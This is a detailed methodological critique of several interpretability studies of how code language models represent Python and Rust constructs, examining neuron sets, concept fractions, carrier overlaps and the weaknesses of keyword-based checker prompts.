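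The choice of $C$ matters only at the lowest threshold, where raising $C$ from 20% to 80% multiplies the mean for node types by five. This is the same effect as in the eight-neuron example, but stronger. At the higher thresholds $C$ makes almost no difference, so the nine settings amount to about five distinct tests. Wilam also writes that the ranking of individual constructs is stable across all nine settings, but reports no rank correlation.

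For the results by layer, Wilam divides the node types with keywords into two groups. The *modular* group consists of six single statements: `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. The *non-modular* group contains the other 18, including `for`, `if`, `def` and `return`. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $C = 80\%$, the concept fractions in per cent are:

| Layer | Modular | Non-modular | Builtins |
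|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

The modular statements differ clearly from layer 3 onwards. This is the study's best evidence that some neurons distinguish a statement, or something that always accompanies it, from its keyword. Even at their peak, though, about 70% of their neurons are also active on the checker prompts.

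### Ten neurons out of sixteen

The abstract of *CSP-Atlas* gives a much higher figure, stating that concept-only neurons make up as much as 62.5% of the most strongly active ones. This comes from one layer and one setting, layer 5 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $C = 80\%$. The neuron counts there are totals for each group:

| Group | Concept-only | Shared | All neurons in $A$ | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
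| 6 modular node types | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 18 non-modular node types | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
| 34 builtins | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0.0% |

The 62.5% is 10 of 16 neurons, summed over six constructs that average fewer than three neurons each. If one of the ten had also been active on the checker prompts, the figure would be 56%, below that of the non-modular group. The non-modular group has slightly more concept-only neurons per construct, 1.8 compared with 1.7.

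All three groups have about one shared neuron per concept: 6 neurons for 6 concepts, 23 for 18 and 36 for 34. The simplest guess is that it is mostly the same neuron each time, one that is strongly active on nearly any program. The released data could be used to check this. If the guess is right, the zero for builtins means that no strong output in this layer consistently indicates, at the last token, which builtin the program contained. It does not mean that the builtins' sets are token-driven, which is what Wilam concludes.

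Layer 5 is also exceptional. The 9.8% mean for node types at this setting appears to be an average over all eight layers, because Wilam's layer figures at the lowest threshold average to roughly the published means for that threshold. If so, layer 5 accounts for about 7 of the 9.8 points, and the other seven layers average only about 3%.

### Four tiers, two of them partly unmeasured

Wilam arranges the 106 concepts in four tiers, from the strongest concept representation to the weakest. The last column gives the highest value from the layer table:

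| Tier | Concepts | With checker prompts | Highest concept fraction by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokenless node types | 19 | 0 | not measured |
| 2. Modular node types | 6 | 6 | 30.4% |
| 3. Non-modular node types | 18 | 18 | 9.7% |
| 4. Builtins | 63 | 34 | 4.9% |

The first tier includes assignments, binary operations and list comprehensions. Wilam placed it at the top because he argues that the model has to encode such constructs structurally, but this overlooks shared symbols such as `=`. He had no measurement to support the placement, since constructs without a keyword have no checker prompts, and therefore no set $B$ or concept fraction. Treating $B$ as empty wouldn't help, because all of these constructs would then have a concept fraction of 100% by definition.

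The lack of checker prompts also affects the bottom tier. According to the Hugging Face card, 48 concepts have none: the 19 tokenless node types and 29 of the 63 builtins. Wilam's argument should apply to both groups, but he puts the node types in the first tier and the builtins in the last. The data support a ranking of only three measured groups, and at the highest threshold the modular and non-modular groups are nearly tied in layer 5.

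### Six statements without a body

Wilam also compared the neuron sets of different constructs. The similarity of two sets $X$ and $Y$ is their *Jaccard index*, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}.$$

A clustering algorithm repeatedly merges the closest groups, producing a tree that can be cut into any number of clusters. When Wilam cut the tree for layer 3 into four clusters, the six modular statements formed one of them. `import` and `break` do very different things, but each of the six statements is complete without a nested body. Wilam concludes that the model organises constructs by computational structure rather than meaning.

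The evidence for this is thin. The six form a single cluster only in layer 3, when the tree is cut into four clusters. In later layers, including layer 5, they are spread over at least two branches, although Wilam reports that they stay closer to each other than to other concepts. He doesn't compare them with random groups of six concepts. He also says the clustering uses concept-only sets for all 106 concepts, but only 58 have checker prompts. The other 48 were presumably clustered using their whole set $A$, including any neurons that are active on all code.

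A second analysis counts the layers in which a concept's neurons overlap with those of its nearest neighbours more than chance would predict, at the 5% significance level. `break` has the highest count, with three of eight layers. If the layers were independent, a given concept would have a 0.6% probability of reaching at least three by chance, and the probability that at least one of the 106 concepts would do so is 46%.

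The lack of a body doesn't distinguish the six constructs either. `return` also has no body, but Wilam counts it as non-modular, on the grounds that constructs in that group need bodies, targets or other structure. By that standard, `assert` and `break` would be non-modular too, since `assert` needs an expression and `break` needs a loop around it.

Another possible explanation is the prompts, each of which has to include a builtin. An `import`, `break`, `continue` or `pass` statement can't contain a call to a builtin such as `len`, so the generator has to put the call somewhere else, and the programs for these constructs may end in similar ways. Because Wilam reads the activations at the last token, similar endings could produce similar sets of neurons. This wouldn't explain why `assert` is in the group, since `assert len(x)` is ordinary code.

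### The tiers and the cluster in larger models

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam applied the method to two dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, with prompts in Python and Rust. He left out the tokenless tier. These are the mean concept fractions for the remaining ones:

| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 31.4% | 14.4% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
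| Non-modular | 9.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 21.3% |
| Builtins (Rust: objects) | 2.4% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

The order holds for Python in Qwen, where the modular statements score 13 times as high as the builtins. In DeepSeek, the two keyword groups change places but score within one percentage point of each other, so the difference between them effectively disappears. In Rust, the order holds in both models, but the highest group scores less than 1.5 times as high as the lowest. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes every construct distinctive. The low position of Python's builtins is the only part of the order that appears in the sparse model and both dense ones.

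These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Wilam reports that nearly every neuron passes at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and that almost none are concept-only at 0.1, so he uses 0.5 throughout. The consistency filter has no effect, because a neuron that passes the threshold on one variation of a prompt passes it on all of them. A threshold of 0.5 may also be strict in one model or layer and lenient in another. In Qwen's late layers, almost every neuron passes.

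The six single statements are grouped together again in this study, but mainly by a different criterion. Wilam classified constructs by how the size of their neuron set changes from layer to layer. In Qwen, only these six Python constructs have a pattern he calls two-phase, with a sharp spike in layers 2 and 3. In DeepSeek, their sets are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grow smoothly. Wilam still counts them as the same group, which is a looser standard than requiring the same pattern in both models. He reports that the group also appears when he clusters constructs by shared neurons in layer 14 of each model, but he gives no significance test for this.

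Wilam did run such tests for Rust, and the results don't fit the idea that structure matters more than meaning. The tightest group in Qwen consists of nine words related to types and traits, including `enum`, `Option` and `Copy`. Their average Jaccard index is 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of the same size. Wilam calls this a semantic grouping because the words belong to several syntactic categories. Control-flow and module keywords, including `break` and `use`, were not significantly more similar to each other than chance (0.129, $p = 0.29$). Wilam chose the groups after inspecting the clustering, which makes the significant results look stronger than they are. He also did not find the type-and-trait group in DeepSeek.

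### Clusters without a fixed threshold

*Calibrated concept profiles* replaces the fixed threshold altogether. For this study of OpenCoder-1.5B, Wilam defines a neuron as a hidden unit and reads it at the construct's first token. Let $a_i$ be its activation there, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and spread of its activation on ordinary code at the same kind of position. The neuron's response to the construct is

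$$\pi_i = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{in role}}\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{other roles}}\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

The first mean covers prompts that contain the construct, and the second covers prompts in which its token has another role. A neuron that is equally active on all code scores zero, so it no longer ends up in every construct's set. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores (7,373 out of 147,456) form the construct's *carrier set*.

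Wilam clustered 169 constructs by the overlap of their carrier sets and checked which known categories the clusters matched. The clusters separated elements of the grammar from builtin names and, to varying degrees, also separated builtin functions, types, exceptions and warnings. These categories come from Wilam's own inventory. The four comprehensions were the only grammatical family to cluster together ($p = 0.004$). The clusters did not separate statements from expressions or group the compound statements (those with a body).

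That last result counts against the explanation for the six single statements. If the presence of a body determined which neurons a construct uses, the compound statements should have formed a group as well. However, Wilam doesn't list the six among the categories he tested, and his model, definition of a neuron and read site all differ from those in *CSP-Atlas*.

Across categories, the most similar pairs combine a statement with a builtin. `del` and `delattr` have an overlap of 0.200, and `global` and `globals` have 0.094, compared with 0.050 for random sets. Wilam attributes this to the two members of each pair doing the same job. But the members are also spelled alike, and `global` and `globals` don't do quite the same thing. `global` declares that a name refers to a global variable, while `globals` returns a dictionary of all global variables.

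The failure to find grammatical families is weaker evidence than the number of constructs suggests. Of the 169 constructs, 143 are builtin names and only 26 are elements of the grammar. Those 26 don't include assignments or binary operations, which failed the entry check. With so many builtins, the clusters will mostly reflect differences among them, and a small grammatical family can only emerge if its members share an unusually large number of neurons.

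## How models tell comprehensions from loops

The words `for x in xs` can open a loop or belong to a comprehension. A neuron that detects the token `for` should respond to both, while one that detects its grammatical role should respond to only one. The checker prompts in *CSP-Atlas* can't distinguish these two kinds of neuron, because they never use `for` in its other role. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam found that the concept fraction of the `for` loop is 5.1 times as high in Rust as in Python, and attributed the difference to the ambiguity of Python's `for`. But the prompts, as Wilam describes them, also contrast loops with text rather than with comprehensions.

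*Calibrated concept profiles* makes the missing comparison in OpenCoder-1.5B. It also compares loops that begin with each of the model's two `for` tokens, one with a leading space and one without.

### Three sets of prompts

For each construct, Wilam generates short programs in which the construct has its role (set A) and programs in which the same token has any other role (set B). Ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct, forms set C, which serves all constructs. For the `for` loop, the relevant lines could look like this:

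| Set | Use of `for` | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | loop | `for gene in genes:` |
| B | string or docstring | `msg = "waiting for input"` |
| B | comment | `n = 3  # one for each user` |
| B | part of a name | `stock = for_sale` |
| B | comprehension | `[g.name for g in genes]` |
| C | none in particular | `total = price * count` |

Wilam builds each program from one of eight structural variants of the construct. A variant of the `for` loop specifies, for example, whether the loop runs over a `range` and whether it ends early. The eight come from 1,280 possible combinations. The surrounding code varies in vocabulary (finance, biology and three other domains), scope (module, function or method) and the amount of unrelated code. Names and neighbouring constructs appear about as often as they do in a collection of 253,398 public Python files, used in place of OpenCoder's unreleased training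 data.

This gives 720 prompts each for A and B. Wilam then draws both sets again, keeping the eight variants but changing the names and surroundings. The difference between the two draws measures noise.

Only a small part of set B has the token in another grammatical role. Eighteen constructs share their token with another construct, and Wilam's two draws for these constructs contain 4,850 prompts with the token in the other role, an average of 269 of 1,440 prompts per construct, or about 19%. In the rest of set B, the token is in a string, docstring, comment or name.

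### From activations to carriers

Some neurons are generally more active on keywords than on names, or more active late in a prompt. Wilam therefore sorts positions into 20 kinds, by the class of the token (keyword, name, symbol, or line break and indentation) and by the fifth of the prompt it falls in. For each neuron and each kind of position, Wilam uses the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the activations in set C to standardise an activation $a$ as $z = (a - \mu)/\sigma$. The neuron's score $\pi$ for a construct is, as before, its mean $z$ over set A minus its mean $z$ over set B. The scores of all neurons together are the construct's *calibrated concept profile*.

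As an example with invented numbers, suppose one neuron's activation on keywords in ordinary code has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.5 in the second fifth of a prompt, and a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0 in the fourth fifth.

| Set | Use of `for` | Fifth of the prompt | Activation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | loop | second | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| A | loop | fourth | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| B | comment | second | 0.6 | 0.4 |
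| B | string | fourth | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | docstring | second | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | part of a name | fourth | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | comprehension | second | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The loop in the fourth fifth has the highest activation but not the highest $z$, because this neuron is often fairly active there. The mean is 2.6 for set A and 0.6 for set B, so the neuron's score for the loop is 2.0. That might well be high enough to put it among the 7,373 neurons in the loop's carrier set.

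Yet this neuron doesn't distinguish loops from comprehensions at all. Its $z$ for the comprehension equals its mean for loops. It separates code from text, and the four text prompts outweigh the comprehension in the average for set B. More generally, let $L$, $M$ and $T$ be a neuron's mean $z$ at `for` in loops, comprehensions and text, and let $w$ be the share of comprehensions in set B. Then

$$\pi_{\text{loop}} = L - (1-w)\,T - w\,M.$$

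If the neuron responds equally to loops and comprehensions ($L = M$), its score is $(1-w)(L-T)$. With $w = 0.19$, that is 81% of the score it would have had without any comprehensions in set B. A plain token detector, which responds equally to every `for`, including those in strings ($L = M = T$), scores zero and therefore can't be a carrier.

### Where in a comprehension Wilam reads the neurons

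According to the main text of *Calibrated concept profiles*, the read site is a construct's first token, which would be the opening bracket in `[x*x for x in xs]`. Comparing a comprehension's carriers with a loop's would then mean comparing `[` with `for`.

The appendix suggests that Wilam read comprehensions at `for` rather than at the bracket. It lists six constructs that share the token `for`: the loop, the `async for` loop and four types of comprehension (list, set and dictionary comprehensions, and generator expressions). These four also pass Wilam's check that at least 80% of prompts have the same token at the read site. Ordinary lists, sets and dictionaries begin with the same brackets but fail this check, because the tokenizer merges the brackets with neighbouring characters. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports a trial with a second model, Pythia-1.4B, in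 which the comprehensions fail the check because the tokenizer splits `for` in the middle of an expression. This split would hardly matter if Wilam read the comprehensions at the bracket.

When the model reaches the `for` in a comprehension, it has already read an open bracket and an expression, which in Python are enough to identify a comprehension. They are also enough to identify its type, since a dictionary comprehension has a colon before `for`, as in `{k: v for`, and a set comprehension doesn't.

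A loop begins with `for`, so at this token the model has read only the code before it. The features that define Wilam's eight loop variants, such as the iterable and the body, come later and can't affect the activations at `for`. The loop's profile therefore describes only the start of a loop and can't show whether the model treats the header and body as a unit.

### Two roles of one token, two tokens of one role

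Wilam compares carrier sets by their overlap, the share of one set's neurons that also belong to the other. The ceiling for a construct is the overlap between its own two draws, 0.872 for the `for` loop. The results at the end of pretraining, after about two trillion tokens, are:

| Pair | Overlap | Shared neurons, of 7,373 |
|---|---|---|
| Indented and module-level `for` loop | 0.494 | 3,642 |
| `for` in a loop and in a comprehension | 0.250–0.266 | 1,843–1,961 |
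| `if` in a statement and in a conditional expression | 0.266 | 1,961 |
| Median pair of constructs | 0.130 | 958 |
| Two random sets | 0.050 | 369 |

Loops and comprehensions share about a quarter of their carriers, which is five times the overlap expected by chance and under a third of the ceiling. Chance is a low baseline because the carrier sets draw heavily on the same neurons. A neuron belongs to about 8 of the 169 sets on average, but Wilam reports that 11% of the neurons belong to no set by the end of training and three neurons belong to all of them. Any two constructs are therefore likely to overlap by more than 5%. The median overlap between pairs, 0.130, is a better baseline, though still a rough one, since over 70% of the pairs consist of two builtin names. The overlap between loops and comprehensions is about twice this median.

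That figure is still low. If most carriers were like the neuron in the invented example, the same neurons would score high for both constructs, and the overlap would be near the ceiling. So most of the neurons that respond most strongly to a loop's `for` are not among those that respond most strongly to a comprehension's `for`. They may still respond to it somewhat, because a neuron just below the 5% cutoff counts as absent.

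Wilam concludes that the model's `for` is "neither a token nor a role". The claim about roles is reasonable, but the method can't establish the claim about tokens because it removes every neuron that responds equally to all uses of `for` before comparing the sets. The overlap between the sets therefore doesn't show how many such neurons there are.

Subtracting one profile from the other would give a more direct test. If the two constructs' B sets had the same text prompts and the same share $w$ of the other role, the responses to text would cancel:

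$$\pi_{\text{loop}} - \pi_{\text{comprehension}} = (1+w)(L - M).$$

The neurons with the largest differences would be those that separate loops from comprehensions, regardless of how they behave in strings. Wilam doesn't report a ranking of neurons by this difference. The near-perfect probe scores on the same pairs show that the information is present, but they don't identify which neurons carry it.

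The comparison between loops and comprehensions also mixes two tokens. An indented loop starts with ` for`, with a leading space, which is the same token a comprehension uses. A loop at module level isn't indented, so it starts with `for`, without the space. The embeddings of the two tokens are as unrelated as those of a random pair, with a cosine of 0.056. A third of the loop prompts are at module level, so some of the difference between loops and comprehensions may come from the token rather than its role. Wilam has already computed carriers for indented loops alone, and comparing those with the comprehensions' carriers would remove this problem.

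Indented and module-level loops allow the opposite comparison, since they have the same role but different tokens. Their overlap is 0.494, about twice that of loops and comprehensions. The ceilings are slightly lower here, at 0.850 for indented loops and 0.837 for module-level ones, because each set comes from fewer prompts. The overlap is 59% of the lower ceiling.

The rest of the difference can't be attributed to the token alone, because every indented loop in these prompts is inside a function or method, so the token and the scope always change together. The prompts include loops in both functions and methods, which have the same token, so the overlap between those two groups would indicate how much scope matters by itself. A `for` in a comment or string also usually follows a space, so subtracting set B may not remove the token's effect from the module-level loops. Both problems would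 tend to lower the measured overlap, so the neurons for loops may depend on the token less than the figure suggests.

Wilam gives an overlap of 0.198 for `async for`, apparently with the ordinary loop. Both are loops, yet they share fewer carriers than a loop and a comprehension do, which doesn't fit a simple preference for role over token. The preceding word may explain this, since `async` already provides almost all the information about what kind of statement this is.

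In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam reports that the overlap between the carriers of the two loop tokens rose during training, from 44% of the ceiling after 4.19 billion tokens to 59% after 2,034 billion. The ceiling for `for` fell from 0.902 to 0.872 over this period, but that alone would raise 44% only to about 45%. The share also rose for all eleven other constructs whose keyword has two tokens, ending between 44% for `match` and 71% for `try`. By contrast, the overlap between different constructs fell for 80% of pairs. Wilam interprets the convergence as a movement from token towards role, which is plausible. The individual neurons in each set keep changing throughout.

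A study using a different method also suggests that models separate the roles of one symbol. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) ran 30,000 code snippets through CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and sorted the vectors of individual tokens into 350 clusters without using labels. They report that the clusters distinguish `<` as a comparison, as a delimiter around a type, and as part of PHP's opening tag `<?`.

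This contrast is less demanding than the one between loops and comprehensions, because the PHP tag occurs in only one language and next to a telltale character. A cluster could therefore reflect the language or the neighbouring text. The study also may not cover `for` at all, since Sharma and colleagues dropped every token with more than 15,000 occurrences, such as `int` and `{`, because very frequent tokens tend to dominate the clusters.

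### How far the results depend on the prompts

Wilam ran nine checks on the profiles. Some cover all 188 constructs in the study, others only a subset.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Second draw of prompts | median cosine of 0.986 between the two profiles |
| Fewer prompts | 56 of 720 give nearly the same profile at the median; the `for` loop needs 120 |
| Random assignment of prompts to A and B | the real profile is at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the random ones |
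| Comparison of two halves of one set | the real profile is at least 6.0 times as large as the 95th percentile of these |
| Longer prompts | affect 49% of neurons for the `for` loop, 2.4% for the median construct |
| Different mixture of prompts | median cosine of 0.91 with the original profile |
| Neighbouring constructs in A and B | differ by up to 23 percentage points for the `for` loop and 68 for `if`, both above the planned limit |
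| Width of intervals | about right for the median construct; too narrow by a factor of 2.47 to 2.86 for comprehensions |
| Minimum value for the spread $\sigma$ | almost no effect |

Only the random assignment and the comparison of halves could have disqualified the method. All 31 constructs that Wilam tested passed both, so the profiles are not an artefact of the arithmetic. The remaining checks show the limits of what one can conclude from the profiles.

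The mixture of prompts matters most. Wilam reweighted the logged features of the prompts as if they had occurred in other proportions. This moved the median profile 2.34 times as far as a second draw did, and only 4 of 188 profiles moved less than they did with the second draw. The overlap of 0.25 between loops and comprehensions therefore holds for this mixture, and another might give a different figure. Longer prompts would change the loop's side of the comparison in particular, since list comprehensions are among the constructs least sensitive to length. Part of the loop's sensitivity comes from extra code moving `for` into a later fifth of the prompt, where the method uses a different mean and spread. When Wilam kept these fixed, the affected share fell from 49% to 31%, which is still high.

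The imperfect matching of neighbouring constructs matters less for `for` than for `if`. Reweighting set B to correct the imbalance hardly changes the loop's carriers, although it moves the whole profile almost three times as far as a second draw does. For `if`, no weighting of the existing prompts removes the imbalance, so its overlap of 0.266 includes an unknown contribution from the surrounding code. Matching A with B also doesn't match the neighbours of one construct with those of another. Loops and comprehensions each have their own typical neighbours, and some of their separate carriers could reflect those neighbours.

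Wilam calculates the narrow intervals by resampling the eight structural variants. For most constructs, these intervals cover the difference between the two draws about as often as they should. To do the same for list comprehensions and generator expressions, they would have to be 2.86 times as wide, for set comprehensions 2.72 times and for dictionary comprehensions 2.47 times. The paper gives no intervals for the overlaps. Those between 0.250 and 0.266 are too close together to rank the comprehension types, but this kind of noise can't explain the gap between them and 0.872.

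### Four comprehensions in one cluster

The four comprehensions were also the only grammatical family that emerged when Wilam clustered all constructs by their carrier sets. He varied the number of clusters from 2 to 32. For each known category, he calculated the *purity*, the share of a cluster's members that belong to the category, and compared it with 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. The comprehensions reached a purity of 1.000 ($p = 0.004$).

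Purity doesn't show that all four comprehensions are in the same cluster, because a cluster of just two would also score 1.000. The p-value suggests that such partial matches score highly on the test, since it implies that about 4 of the 1,000 shuffles did as well as the real labels. If a perfect score required a cluster with all four comprehensions and nothing else, a shuffle would achieve it about once in 33 million attempts. Wilam doesn't report how many carriers the comprehensions share with one another, which would show whether all four are in the same cluster.

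The result may also depend on how the method standardises activations. When Wilam used one mean and spread per neuron instead of separate ones for each of the 20 kinds of position, no grammatical family clustered significantly, though the categories of builtins still did. But he corrected for multiple tests in this second analysis, and a p-value of 0.004 might not have been significant after that correction either. So the comprehensions may still be close together under the simpler method.

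Even a firm cluster would not show what the shared neurons respond to. Wilam reads all four comprehensions at the same token, after an open bracket and an expression. A neuron that responds to any keyword inside an open bracket would score high on all four, because the loops in set B are never inside a bracket and the comments and names need not be. Gao and colleagues traced a depth signal in their sparse model, which shows that a small network can learn to track brackets.

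Another keyword inside a bracket, such as `not` in `f(not x)`, would be a suitable control. Neurons that respond to it as strongly as to the `for` of a comprehension track the bracket, while those that respond only to `for`, and only inside a bracket, combine the two clues that identify a comprehension in Python.

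## Why contrasts based on keywords miss assignments and binary operations

Wilam could compare loops with comprehensions because both contain the keyword `for`. Assignments and binary operations contain no keyword, and methods that start from keywords fail on them for several reasons. Most of these problems come from the prompts and the read site, so better experiments could fix them.

### No keyword to put in a string

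The 19 tokenless node types in *CSP-Atlas* have no checker prompts, so Wilam has nothing to subtract from their neuron sets. He names seven of these types: `Assign`, `AugAssign` (as in `x += 1`), `BinOp`, `Compare`, `Call`, `Dict` and `ListComp`. *What, Where, and How* leaves out all tokenless constructs.

Symbols can go into strings too, though. `print("x = 1")` contains "=" but no assignment, and `print("a + b")` contains a plus sign but no binary operation. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam generates out-of-role prompts for all 188 constructs, including `Assign` and `BinOp`. But moving a symbol into a string rules out only the crudest kind of neuron:

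| The neuron responds to | `x = 1` | `print("x = 1")` | `f(x=1)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| every "=" | active | active | active |
| every "=" outside text | active | inactive | active |
| assignments | active | inactive | inactive |

The string exposes the first neuron but can't distinguish the second from the third. Distinguishing them requires a keyword argument, where "=" has its other grammatical role. Wilam includes such other roles for 18 constructs, but the tokens he lists are `for`, `def`, `with`, `if`, `:`, `{` and `[`. Six constructs share `for`, and the total would reach 18 if each of the other six tokens had two, so the other roles of "=" and of the arithmetic operators are apparently missing.

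*What, Where, and How* also excludes Rust's ownership operators `&`, `*` and `'`, because Wilam considers their tokens inseparable from the concept, but each has a second role in Rust. `&b` borrows a value, while `a & b` combines the bits of two numbers. `*p` follows a reference, while `a * p` multiplies. A single quote can begin a lifetime or a character literal. Wilam reports concept fractions near zero for these operators and counts this as a successful check of the method. Without a contrast between the two roles, these low fractions are little evidence about whether the models represent borrowing.

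### What a surviving neuron set shows

Because subtraction is not possible for the tokenless constructs in *CSP-Atlas*, the main evidence for them is that their neuron sets survive the intersection over about 30 builtins. Wilam says random sets would not.

To check this, suppose a neuron is active on each prompt with probability $p$, whatever the prompt contains. It passes for one builtin if it is active on at least a share $C$ of the 50 prompts, and it survives if it passes for all $k$ builtins:

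$$q = \Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(50, p) \ge 50\,C\big], \qquad \Pr[\text{survival}] = q^k.$$

With $k = 30$, the probabilities of survival are:

| Share of prompts on which the neuron is active | $C = 20\%$ | $C = 80\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.005 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the lowest threshold, shown in the first row, roughly a quarter of the outputs count as active. With $C = 20\%$, a neuron firing at random at this rate has a survival probability of 0.005, so about ten of the 2,048 neurons in each layer would survive by chance. The sets would therefore not be empty at Wilam's loosest setting, even if every neuron fired at random. With $C$ at 50% or 80%, random firing at this rate would leave no neurons, as he says.

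But some neurons may be active more often than others. Suppose 20 of the 2,048 neurons are active on every Python program and the rest are active at random on about 24% of prompts. The average is still about 25%, but at $C = 80\%$, the set for every construct would consist of the same 20 neurons and contain no information about the construct. A neuron active on only 95% of programs would also be practically certain to be included in a construct's set.

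Subtraction can remove every neuron that survives the intersection. In layer 5 at the strictest setting, it removed all 36 surviving neurons for builtins. Wilam reports only the counts before subtraction for `Assign` and `BinOp`, so their sets could resemble either group.

*What, Where, and How* repeats the argument for two dense models, where it is even weaker. In Qwen's late layers, the sets contain almost every neuron, so few neurons are ruled out however many sets are intersected. Wilam interprets neurons that pass the threshold on all variations of a prompt as stable concept detectors, but a neuron with a large output on all code would also pass.

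The released neuron sets would allow a partial check. For each neuron in the `Assign` set, one could count how many of the other 105 sets contain it, and discard the neurons that appear in most of them. This would remove the always-active neurons, but it might also remove neurons that do respond to assignments, because programs written to illustrate a loop or a `print` call often contain assignments too.

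### Checker prompts that contain assignments

The checker prompts have the same problem. A checker for `break` must not contain a `Break` node, but it can contain any other construct, and each of Wilam's five published examples contains a tokenless one:

| Where the keyword is | Example | Tokenless construct |
|---|---|---|
| string | `msg = "for break results"` | `Assign` |
| comment | `x = 42 # break` | `Assign` |
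| longer name | `breakdown_count = 5` | `Assign` |
| dictionary key | `{"break": True}` | `Dict` |
| printed text | `print("break time")` | `Call` |

These prompts can test whether a neuron distinguishes `break` statements from the word "break", but they are useless as negative examples for assignments because three of the five are assignments. Subtracting the neurons that are active on them could remove the neurons that represent assignments.

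The overlap can also distort the results for constructs with keywords. Suppose the five kinds of checker are equally common and resemble the examples. A neuron that is active whenever a program contains a call would then be active on 20% of the checkers, and one for assignments would be active on 60%. At $C = 20\%$, both count as active on the keyword. Many of the programs with a real `break` also contain a call, since each has to use a builtin. If the call neuron is active on enough of them, it is counted among the shared neurons, which Wilam describes as token-driven, even though it does not respond to the word `break`.

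This may help explain why the concept fractions of node types depend so strongly on $C$ at the lowest threshold.

*Calibrated concept profiles* contains a measured case of the same kind. Every out-of-role prompt for `while` contains a comparison, compared with 69% of the prompts with a real `while` loop. If a neuron's standardised activation is higher by $r$ in prompts with a comparison, this mismatch adds

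$$0.69\,r - 1.00\,r = -0.31\,r$$

to its score for `while`. A neuron that responds to both loops and comparisons would therefore look less responsive to loops than it is. Wilam could not correct for this, because no weighting of the existing prompts gives both sets the same share of comparisons.

A control for assignments needs prompts that contain "=" but no assignment, even in the surrounding code. `import math  # x = 1` and `print("x = 1")` both qualify, but they contain an import and a call, since every Python statement consists of some construct. The best possible control varies these other constructs and includes them equally often alongside real assignments.

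### Constructs that have already ended

*CSP-Atlas* records activations at the last token of each program, which may come well after the construct. The generator sometimes adds unrelated code after it, and the program may in any case continue:

```python
total = a + b
print(total)
```

At the final parenthesis, the assignment is over. Three neurons that all have something to do with assignments could behave quite differently across these two lines:

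| The neuron signals | at `=` | at `b` | at the first line break | at the final `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an assignment in progress | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| the end of an assignment | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| an assignment earlier in the program | inactive | inactive | active | active |

Only the third neuron can be detected from the last token. Wilam acknowledges that reading one position may capture only part of a representation spread over several. Reading only the last token also favours neurons that record past events over those that respond while the model is processing the construct, because a neuron has to be active there despite varying amounts of code after the construct.

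A transformer can easily record that a construct appeared earlier, even after the construct has ended. In Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, for instance, brackets that have already closed still count. A record of past assignments could help the model, for example because an assigned name is likely to occur again. But such a record differs from a representation of the assignment as a unit with a target and a value.

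The read site also affects the checkers. In `x = 42 # break`, the last token is part of the comment, a few tokens after the assignment has ended. A neuron that tracks assignments in progress would be inactive there, while one that tracks past assignments would be active. How much the assignments in the checkers matter therefore depends on which kind of neuron the model has, and we can't tell which from the last token alone.

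### One construct, several tokens

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam instead reads each construct at its start. His comparison of a token's roles makes sense only if the token is the same in each role, so he requires the most common piece of text at the read site to appear there in at least 80% of the prompts. This must hold both with and without the construct, in both draws of the prompts.

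Of the 188 constructs, 19 fail this requirement:

| Share of the most common token | Constructs |
|---|---|
| 0.250 | `BinOp`, `Call`, `Compare`, `List` |
| 0.371 | `Dict`, `Tuple` |
| 0.375 | `Attribute`, `AugAssign`, `Set`, `UnaryOp` |
| 0.406 | `Assign` |
| 0.500–0.542 | `Slice`, `Starred`, `FunctionDef`, `AsyncFunctionDef`, `ClassDef`, `Subscript` |
| 0.617–0.625 | `AnnAssign`, `BoolOp` |

The exact cutoff hardly matters, since the highest share among the failures is 0.625 and the lowest among the other constructs is 0.873. The overall failure rate of 10% understates how often grammatical constructs fail, because all 143 builtin names pass and the 19 failures are all among the 45 grammatical constructs. Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* uses the same 169 constructs, so it has no results for assignments or binary operations either.

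These 19 constructs differ from the 19 tokenless node types of *CSP-Atlas*. Wilam names seven of those node types, and six of them are on both lists. The seventh, `ListComp`, passes the new requirement, apparently because he reads it at `for`. `FunctionDef` and `ClassDef` have keywords but fail the requirement because the out-of-role prompts contain `def` and `class` both with and without a leading space. The two lists therefore share between 6 and 17 types. Lacking a keyword and lacking a consistent token at the read site are separate problems, and `Assign` and `BinOp` have both.

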